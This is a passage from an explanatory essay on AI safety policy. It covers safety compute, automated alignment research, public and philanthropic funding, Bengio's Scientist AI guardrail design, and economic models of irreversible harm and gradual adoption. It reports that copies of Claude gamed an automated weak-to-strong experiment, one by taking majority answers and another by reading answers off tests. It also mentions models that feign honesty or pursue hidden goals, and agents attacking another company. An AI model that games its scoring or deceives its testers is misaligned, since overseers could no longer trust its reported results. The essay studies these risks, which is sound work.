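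This can help a funder judge whether a project improves safety by more than a stronger model would anyway. It is less useful for policing how compute is used, because a project can improve honesty and still produce a training trick that speeds up capability research. But separating safety work from capability work perfectly may not be necessary, because a pause in Gan's model keeps most of its benefit even when some of the safety compute also advances capabilities.

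### Publication in place of classification

The AI Futures Project's rule would avoid most of this sorting by requiring companies to publish the work they do with compute reserved for safety. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold particular details. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the researchers still published any capability advances.

Publication removes a company's private advantage from cheating, but the advance is still dangerous. A better training method would reach every developer at once, including foreign ones that American rules hadn't slowed. Some safety research also works less well in public. If developers describe exactly how they catch a misbehaving model, the description may end up in the training data of later models.

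The project's second option is to keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety work, estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models, and adjust the required share accordingly. This protects sensitive methods, but auditors would again have to make the hardest judgement, which is how much the company would gain. A mixed system may work better, in which companies must publish most research but auditors privately review work on monitoring and security.

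### How quickly extra resources produce results

Safety knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to the compute and staff moved to it. Gan assumes diminishing returns to compute, and adding people has similar limits, because experienced researchers must take time from their experiments to train newcomers. Anthropic has chosen fairly well whom to move, since reinforcement learning engineers already know how to build training environments, many of which need repair, and inference engineers know the systems that monitors run on. They can probably fix such things within weeks, but new ideas about how to align a much more capable model could take far longer.

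AI models might shorten that time by turning chips directly into research labour. Anthropic tested this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), using a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to teach a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

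$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{method}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's performance, $P_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, and $P_{\text{method}}$ is its performance when it learns from the weak teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

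Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude, which could run experiments and share findings, then worked for five days and recovered 97%. The copies used about 800 hours of research time in total and cost roughly $18,000. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112 hours, so much of the advantage may have come from running many attempts at once. That is still encouraging for a company with spare chips, because it can add copies of a model much faster than it can train staff.

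The result was weaker outside the original task. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47% on coding, and it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The experiment also covered only one problem, which Anthropic chose partly because a computer could score every attempt. IFP warns that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier ones, and much of alignment is messier. For instance, no automatic score can show whether a model will stay honest once it can deceive its testers.

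The copies of Claude also tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher. On the coding task, another ran the programs against tests and read off the correct answers. Anthropic's researchers noticed and disqualified these entries. If thousands of copies worked on problems that have no reliable score, people would have far more results to check, and each would be much harder to check. A company that moved all its spare chips into automated alignment research would therefore soon need to move many of its best researchers into reviewing that work.

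## Public and philanthropic money for safer lines of research

A company that runs its own safety research chooses which problems to study, and it has little reason to develop a kind of AI that might replace its main product. Governments and foundations can pay for such research. They have far less money than the companies, so where they spend it matters a lot.

A funder can refuse or withdraw a grant, as the US government did when it paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This works best where researchers have few other sources of funding. A funder can also attach conditions, such as requiring a developer to publish its safety results or give the funder a board seat. It can pay for an alternative technology that companies are neglecting, or for defences, such as systems that detect a new pathogen early, so that a dangerous model does less harm.

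### Which lines of research people call dangerous

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, object to the leading companies' main project of building general agents that plan and act on their own across almost every task. They argue that nobody can specify a goal precisely enough to prevent a very capable agent from following its letter while violating its spirit. An agent might also learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour later, and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. Since the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is, they invoke the precautionary principle.

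They treat some agents as more dangerous than others. A developer can make an agent safer by limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can do, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. A funder could write limits like these into a grant.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is even more worried about automated AI research. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he asked companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. He warned that such a system might only be pretending to be honest.

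Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, has said that today's AI systems don't pose catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). Bengio mainly fears their successors, so a funder could agree with LeCun and still refuse to pay for fully automated research. IFP takes the risks of automated research seriously but thinks full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

### Principles for choosing what to fund

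Differential technology development means trying to get protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Superintelligence*. The idea concerns the order in which inventions arrive, so a funder can follow it without believing that anyone can stop a dangerous technology for good. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version in China's Warring States era. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

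In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest that governments and philanthropists setting research priorities could delay a risky technology while paying for one that makes it safer, defends people against it or replaces it. For this to work, funders must be able to foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and his co-authors think both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

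Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his similar principle defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up technology in general, especially technology that helps people defend themselves more than it helps them cause harm. He also wants the technology to be decentralised and democratic. This rules out some projects that would pass Bostrom's test. For example, a surveillance system might prevent attacks with engineered viruses but give a few officials power over everyone else.

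Both principles are hard to apply when the same tool can be used to attack and defend. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. A funder can partly avoid this problem by paying to fix the flaws. IFP proposes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of flaws. Attackers would gain little from the translated code, although the project still needs capable coding models.

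Biology is harder because defence is slower and more expensive than attack. In IFP's analysis, attackers mostly lack information, while defenders need factories and equipment, so AI will probably help attackers more. IFP wants the US government to spend $80 million a year on a network that sequences genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients to look for new pathogens. It argues that with stronger defences, society could tolerate more capable models before having to slow development.

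### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, an alternative to general agents. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true without aiming for any particular outcome, much like a weather model. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

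*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Scientist AI in technical detail. An ordinary language model learns to imitate text in which people lie or scheme, and may pick up human drives. For Scientist AI, developers would first convert most training text into records of who said what. If a drug company claims on its website that a pill cures migraine, the dataset would record only that the company made the claim, and when. Direct measurements, completed computations and proofs can go in as facts.

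The Predictor has to treat "the pill cures migraine" as an unknown that might explain the company's claim. The company's wish to sell pills might explain it too. From all this evidence the Predictor estimates

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D)$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context, $D$ is the dataset and $P_0$ is what the system assumed before seeing any data. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns a probability to each, and people can read them.

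The most important safety rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast makes customers withdraw their money. If training rewarded the accuracy of such forecasts, the Predictor might learn to cause events it could then predict. Scientist AI therefore trains on a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions by how well they performed in use. They can add later events to the data only for a future training run.

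As a guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer or allows an action, $p_1$, and if it does not, $p_0$. The guardrail blocks the output when

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit that people set. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, the case that *AI Safety* (2026) uses. If the patch would raise the probability of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is about 2.3, and a limit of 1 would block it. An increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives the same 2.3, so a single limit would be too strict for some harms or too loose for others. *AI Safety* also recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems wise for a system whose own estimates might be wrong.

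### The safety argument and its critics

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how closely they fit the training target, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

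Bengio and his co-authors argue that $R$ is tiny because a catastrophe would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, and that $C$ is modest because training never rewards that pattern. They haven't measured either number, and $C$ could be very large if dangerous behaviour happened to accompany something that training does favour. The theorem is useful because it identifies what researchers would have to show, but it is not yet evidence that a real system would be safe. They specify what the conversion of training data must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Their guarantee doesn't cover human misuse or honest mistakes.

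Critics think the distinction between predictors and agents is too sharp. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays whichever move it rates highest. The two still differ in training, which selects an agent's outputs for their results but would select the Predictor's for their accuracy. But an accurate answer to "What plan would work best?" could still be a dangerous plan.

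Bengio accepts that the world wants agents. He told Wiblin that an honest predictor could become an agent by estimating which actions would achieve a user's goal and also meet a safety goal, and that he was working to extend his guarantees to such a system. The July paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, so the version companies would most want to buy has the least published support.

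Others say Scientist AI will arrive too late. Bengio replies that developers could keep almost all their existing data and techniques, and that the stakes justify trying several approaches. He also thinks his design might be more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements. If he is right about capability, however, his work could speed up the AI race, and funders would have to consider that.

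### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Economists have studied how to move research from a harmful technology to a safer one, mostly with energy in mind. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous modelled scientists who choose between clean and dirty technology according to what pays better. When buyers can easily switch, the more advanced technology has the larger market, so it attracts more research and moves further ahead. A simplified form of their result, for a safer technology $s$ and a riskier one $r$, is

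$$\frac{\text{reward for research on } s}{\text{reward for research on } r} \approx \left(\frac{A_s}{A_r}\right)^{(1-a)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

$A$ measures how advanced each technology is, and $a$ is the share of machines in production, set at one third. The elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the exponent is 2. If the safer technology is half as advanced, research on it earns a quarter as much, and a subsidy has to make up a fourfold difference. If the government waits until the riskier technology is four times as advanced, the difference grows to sixteenfold and catching up takes longer. Once the safer technology is ahead, profit keeps researchers working on it and the subsidy can end.

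This works only if the two technologies are close substitutes, which in the model means $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, use of the dirty technology keeps growing after a temporary subsidy, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the technologies are complements, like cars and tyres, and improving one increases demand for the other.

How long Scientist AI would need subsidies depends on the product. A system that only answers questions is a poor substitute for an agent that does the work, so it might need support indefinitely. A guardrail complements agents by making them safer and therefore more attractive to buyers. An agentic Scientist AI could be a close substitute for other agents, so a temporary subsidy might be enough, but only if Bengio can make it safe.

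### The case for backing the leading technology

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more sceptical about moving researchers to an alternative, because a regulator usually doesn't know in advance which technology is harmful. In his model, people learn this mostly through use. He agrees, however, that an early lead can lock society into a technology. For example, after light-water reactors won the contract to power US submarines, companies adopted them for civilian power, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and probably better safety.

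Gans finds that more research on the leading technology can also protect society. Suppose each step of progress brings benefits worth 10 and the technology turns out to cause harm worth 15. After one step society should abandon it, but after two steps the benefits of 20 outweigh the harm. Putting more scientists on the leading technology makes a second step more likely, and may do more good than building up an alternative. Gans also finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology in advance.

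The argument is reasonable for moderate harms but fits AI catastrophes badly. In the model, harm never outweighs more than two steps of progress, whereas losing control of AI could outweigh any benefit. A company also couldn't compensate anyone after such a disaster. The model's assumptions about learning are too optimistic. If a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, that chance falls to 11% once half the economy has used it without trouble, and to zero once the whole economy has. But trouble-free use wouldn't rule out harm from a misaligned AI that behaves well until it has enough power.

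### How the sums compare

LawZero began with nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million in donations, but Bengio said a model at frontier scale would cost billions.

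In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (about US$215 million) to the nonprofit LawZero. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero (2026) says the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* notes that LawZero is a nonprofit partly to protect it from market and government pressure. If the whole sum arrives, governments will have supplied more than four fifths of its funding, and their ministers also want national AI industries.

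According to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, which is about $83 million an hour.

| Money for safety | Amount | Time the four companies would take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | up to US$215 million over several years | 2.6 hours |
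| Donations to LawZero by April 2026 | $35 million | 25 minutes |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | about $40 million | 29 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year | about an hour |
| IFP's proposed budget for the US testing centre | $84 million a year | about an hour |

These items cover different periods and leave out many funders, so they don't add up to a total for the field. But even $1 billion a year would be about 0.14% of the companies' planned spending. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the companies' data centres also run search, video and cloud services, and their own safety research isn't in the table. Even so, outside funders can't outspend the companies on computing power.

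### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years for general support. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership, which it hoped would influence OpenAI's approach to safety. It disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei.

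Critics say the grant was meant to make the AI race safer but helped OpenAI, the company that went on to start it. OpenAI was free to spend the money on capability research, and support from a safety-minded donor may have helped it recruit. Defenders reply that richer backers would have funded OpenAI anyway, and that a board seat was worth having.

The grant mattered more than the same amount would today. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had raised about $135 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy provided more than a fifth. The grant therefore probably brought some capability research forward, but nobody can say by how much. After Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, a foundation could have withdrawn without noticeably slowing OpenAI.

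The influence it bought did not last either. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Safety-minded directors could vote, but they couldn't overrule the people who supplied the company's money and labour.

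### What happens when funders withdraw

If a foundation withdraws $10 million from capability research and investors replace 90% of it, capability research shrinks by only $1 million. If the foundation then spends the $10 million on safety research that nobody else would fund, safety research grows by the full amount. Investors would probably replace nearly all of the money withdrawn from frontier capability research, so the new use of the money matters much more than the withdrawal.

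Private investors will also fund unusual approaches if they expect a product. LeCun's start-up, which is developing an alternative to today's language models, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is nearly five times what two governments promised LawZero. Public money adds most where research benefits everyone but produces little to sell.

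Verification, for example, is a small field. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to check how others use AI chips, and that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A government could roughly double the field for less than the price of one large data centre. IFP also proposes prizes, including a contest in which teams make mock agreements, then win money for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. The US government has funded verification research before, through Project Vela, which studied how to detect Soviet nuclear tests.

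Paying companies directly is riskier. IFP suggests that the US government could subsidise computing power for their alignment teams, but a company might accept $10 million and cut its own safety budget by the same amount. The subsidy would then pay for whatever the company did with the savings, possibly capability research. To prevent this, a government could pay only for safety work beyond what the company did the year before, but the company would first have to let an auditor examine its safety budget.

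## Why irreversible harm favours small steps

Funders, companies and regulators have to decide about a technology before they know how dangerous it is. If they could undo every mistake, they could try it and stop when something went wrong. Economists have argued since the 1970s that irreversible harm calls for more caution, even from someone who doesn't mind taking risks. How much more caution it calls for depends largely on whether people can learn about the danger by waiting or only by using the technology.

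### Option value

*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. Its example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but once they build it, they can't get the forests back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made a similar argument about developing wild land.

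Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists usually call it quasi-option value because they use "option value" for something else. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better of two immediate choices, going ahead or giving up the project for good. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and people can learn more in the meantime.

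Option value doesn't rule out irreversible decisions. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress that immediate development can still be right if it earns enough. Option value may also matter less than more ordinary questions. The OECD cites an estimate for Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value had much less effect on the decision to conserve than the way they counted the forests' benefits to other countries.

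### A worked example

Suppose a technology earns 10 in each of two periods if people use it fully. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case full use causes a single lasting harm of 100. A trial at one tenth of the scale earns a tenth as much and causes a tenth of the harm.

| Choice in the first period | Sum | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use it fully at once | 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 | 0 |
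| Wait, and learn the truth | 0 + 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial that reveals the truth, with lasting harm | 1 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 | 7 |
| Run the same trial, with reversal cutting the harm to 1 | 1 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 | 8.8 |

Full use earns 20 over the two periods, and its expected harm is also 20. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10. If people then learn whether the technology is safe, there is an 80% chance that they can use it in the second period, so the option value of waiting is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If they learn nothing, full use in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so they should not use the technology, and waiting has no option value.

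The trial earns 1 and has a 20% chance of causing a harm of 10. If it shows that the technology is safe, people use it fully in the second period. (The sum assumes that they close a dangerous trial. If its harm is lasting and has already happened, keeping the trial open would add 0.2.)

The trial gains 1 more than waiting and learning the truth, but loses a fifth of whatever harm it would do. It is therefore the better choice only if reversal can bring that harm below 5. If waiting would reveal nothing, the trial is far better even when its harm is lasting, because it is worth 7 and waiting is worth 0.

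Research during a delay may also miss a real danger. In this example, a clean result justifies full use only if the research had at least a 56% chance of finding a real danger. With weaker research, the probability of danger stays above 10% even after a clean result, so the expected harm exceeds the 10 that people would earn. If the research had an 80% chance of finding the danger, waiting would be worth 4.4.

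The example assumes that waiting is harmless, but it may not be. The OECD points out that global warming continues while governments wait for better science. Existing AI models likewise remain in use during a pause, and Li Gan counts the danger from them separately in a hazard model.

### When people learn by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. They find that adoption should be gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. They also find that a faster-growing technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly.

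The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, the danger becomes apparent at a random time, and some of the sectors using it can't switch back. The harm in each sector is proportional to how productive the new technology has become. For example, a language model that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation.

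As time passes without a disaster, people learn that the technology is less likely to be dangerous. A crucial assumption is that they learn just as fast if nobody uses it. If the probability of danger starts at 20%, and the danger would take 20 years on average to appear, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

In the 2023 working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman derive a rule for when a sector should switch. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the rule is

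$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the rates at which the two technologies improve. The probability of danger is $\mu$, the rate at which a danger would appear is $\lambda$, and the chance that the sector can't switch back is $\eta$. The harm is $\delta$ times the sector's output, and $\rho$ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left-hand side is what the sector gains now by switching, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

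In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back. Harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They report that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The rule also gives the dates along the way:

| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched |
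|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

The least harmful sectors adopt the technology first. In the slower-growth case, half the sectors switch in the first 17 years and the rest in the next 8. Adoption accelerates because, as the probability of danger approaches zero, each year without a disaster makes the technology acceptable in many more sectors.

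The faster technology starts earlier because it soon becomes much better than the old one. It finishes later partly because its potential harm grows with its productivity. Also, when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of that value, while a permanent disaster could destroy an enormous amount of it.

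This result assumes that growth continues indefinitely at close to the discount rate. That is a strong assumption, so the dates in the table are a poor guide to how long real companies should wait. The reason for delay applies more generally, because a more capable technology can easily do more lasting harm.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. In the worked example, a company that bore a tenth of the harm would value immediate full use at 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 18 and waiting at no more than 8. The sectors where the technology does the most harm might even adopt it first. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could damage democracy while making money for social media platforms.

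A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some temporary ban limited to the most harmful sectors would be better than no regulation. The regulator would need to know in advance which sectors those are, but would not need to calculate a separate tax for each one.

### When people learn by using the technology

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) questions the assumption that people learn about harms equally fast whether or not they use the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through use.

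His model has two periods. Use brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage $d$. The chance of noticing a real harm in the first period equals the scale of use, so full use always reveals it and use at one tenth of the scale has only a 10% chance. In the reversible case, people can stop in the second period and avoid further damage. Full use at the start is then worthwhile if the probability of harm $\mu$ satisfies

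$$\mu \le \frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d+\beta b}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With a benefit of 10, damage of 100 and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 18%. Without a chance to learn, it would be 10%. People should accept an expected loss in the first period because, if no harm appears, they can use the technology with confidence in the second.

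Small trials do badly under these assumptions. At a 15% probability of harm, full use is worth 10 − 15 + 0.85 × 10 = 3.5. A one-tenth trial has an expected loss of 0.5 and will probably miss the harm, so even a trial that found no harm would not justify going further. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an opinion piece by the same economist, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. The two positions are compatible if small experiments reveal more than the model allows, or if people can't easily withdraw the technology later.

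The irreversible case is closer to that recommendation. People can't reduce their use in the second period, even if they have discovered harm. With the same numbers and an 8% probability of harm, they would adopt fully if they had no chance to learn, but would do better to start at about 64% of full use if they could learn. At an 11% probability, they would avoid the technology if they had no chance to learn, but would do better to start at about 45% if they could. The table gives Gans's general results for how a chance to learn changes first-period use.

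| How people learn | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | More use | Less use if they expect a net benefit; possibly more if they expect a net loss |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less use if they expect a net benefit; no change if they expect a net loss |

Charlier reaches a similar conclusion in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using genetically modified organisms as an example. The usual reason for delay can disappear if information comes only from making an irreversible commitment.

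Whether people have to go ahead with development to learn more depends on the case. Fisher and Hanemann point out that a company has to drill off California to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of native plants with or without development. They think people can learn about environmental damage more often through separate research than through development.

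Laboratory tests and experience from public use both seem important for AI. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. For example, a test may show that students can cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will adapt over several years. Developers can test for hacking ability before release, so that danger gives them much less reason to rush into public use.

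If governments are prepared to limit the damage from disinformation or cyberattacks, they gain less from discovering the harm early. In Gans's reversible case, such preparations therefore weaken the argument for speeding up adoption in order to learn. They still make adoption safer, and they can justify faster adoption when use is irreversible and learning happens in the laboratory.

### A speed limit for both kinds of learning

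In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow information about a technology to come from time, from scale or from a combination of the two, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used the technology for years. They ask what policy a regulator should choose when it doesn't know how a company learns or how much the company cares about harm to others.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a company decides in each period how far to scale it up but can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is keener to expand than society would be, because it bears less of the harm or keeps more of the gains. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path the company might take.

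Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit guarantees society at least as much in the worst case as any other policy. The limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets it by working out how far it would scale up if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. In the worked example, if only a trial could reveal the danger, the cap would be one tenth of full use in the first period. In the second, it would rise to full use if the trial showed that the technology was safe, and stay at one tenth otherwise.

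If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no tax or rule can do better than the regulator controlling the technology directly, so that result is the most any policy can guarantee. A company that expands as fast as the speed limit allows follows the same path as it would under direct control. A company that expands more slowly has either seen bad news or wants to stay small in case bad news arrives. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, any reason that makes it hold back is good enough for society too. The speed limit leaves the company free to act on these private doubts, so society never does worse than under direct control.

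The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that is time-consistent, at least when the number of possible technology levels is finite. This means the regulator has no reason to abandon it later, whatever the company has done. Otherwise, companies might expand in the hope of forcing a change in the rules. Other policies can match the original guarantee without being time-consistent. For instance, if a company's taxes fell as it approached the cap, it might keep expanding despite its doubts, and the regulator would do better to remove that incentive.

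The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a regulator that knew a company well might do better on average with a tax. The limit is also hard to calculate, because the regulator has to know what it would do with the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. The AI Futures Project's idea of tightening compute floors when capabilities rise too fast is a rough practical version of such a limit.

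Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even without that incident, one good outcome would be weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

### Dangers that appear only above a threshold

The case for small steps depends on the assumptions that small trials are informative and do less harm than full use. Both can be false if a danger appears only above some level of capability.

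Suppose that, in the worked example, the danger appears only above half of full use. A trial at one-tenth of full use then causes no harm, but it also reveals nothing about the danger. People who understand this can keep the trial running for both periods and earn 2. If people instead mistake the lack of harm for proof of safety and move to full use, the expected value is 1 + 10 − 20 = −9. That is worse than full use from the start, because they lose most of the first period's earnings and take the same risk.

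A small trial can also do the full harm. Limiting a new model to a hundred users doesn't make it less capable, and a single copy might be enough to cause a disaster. If a one-tenth trial of a dangerous technology caused the whole harm of 100, it would reveal the danger too late to prevent the harm, and the trial's expected value would be 1 − 20 + 8 = −11.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without harm lowers the estimated probability of danger. But if the danger comes only from AI systems that nobody has built, 20 harmless years with weaker ones should leave the probability at 20%, not lower it to 8%. In Gans's model, more use always makes people more likely to notice harm, but a hundred million people may use a safe system and learn nothing about its dangerous successor.

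Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for information that arrives only at high levels of a technology, so their speed limit can apply even when trials at low levels are uninformative. But they assume that every increase in the level of a bad technology makes society worse off. This excludes a technology that is useful up to a threshold and disastrous above it, which is what many people fear AI will be.

Fisher and Hanemann had already asked how much development is needed before it produces information. The answer strongly affects how large a trial should be. If the first small step reveals most of what people need to know, they should take it, then stop to look at the results. But if useful information comes only near full scale, a small trial mostly delays the decision.

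Economists have proposed several extensions, though none removes the threshold problem. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose letting a regulator either approve a model for immediate release or require a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find this better than taxing harm, because a regulator can't observe how dangerous a developer believes its model is. The approach still depends on the sandbox containing the model and the trial revealing the danger.

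Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which a bad technology can become good over time, as researchers and governments develop protections. Expanding slowly then gives people time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it. They assume that harms are harder to fix at larger scales, which strengthens the case for doing this work before capabilities rise.

Researchers can sometimes make a trial more informative by deliberately provoking the danger, as Anthropic did when it trained a model on environments that rewarded cheating. Such experiments may let researchers see how a dangerous tendency develops while models are still too weak to do much damage. However, they can test only for dangers that researchers have thought of, and a more capable model may behave differently.

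Developers could also make each new model only slightly more capable than the last, so that they are less likely to jump far beyond a threshold without noticing. This helps if the first dangerous model does limited harm and people recognise the warning. If that model could cause the entire disaster, the evidence has to come from research done before anyone trains it.

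## What makes an AI experiment reversible

Starting small protects people only if someone can take the step back. A company that calls a trial reversible often means that it can switch the model off, but this doesn't restore a deleted record or make a stolen password secret again. Before approving a trial, an experimenter should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Can we stop it, including every copy of the model?
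2. Can we find everything it affected?
3. Can we undo those effects?
4. Does a particular person have the authority to stop it, and enough time to do so?

The time available depends on how quickly the model can do lasting harm. The experimenters need

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the model's first unauthorised action to the first harm that nobody can undo. A developer can measure the left-hand side in a drill, but usually has to guess the right-hand side.

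### Training and internal use

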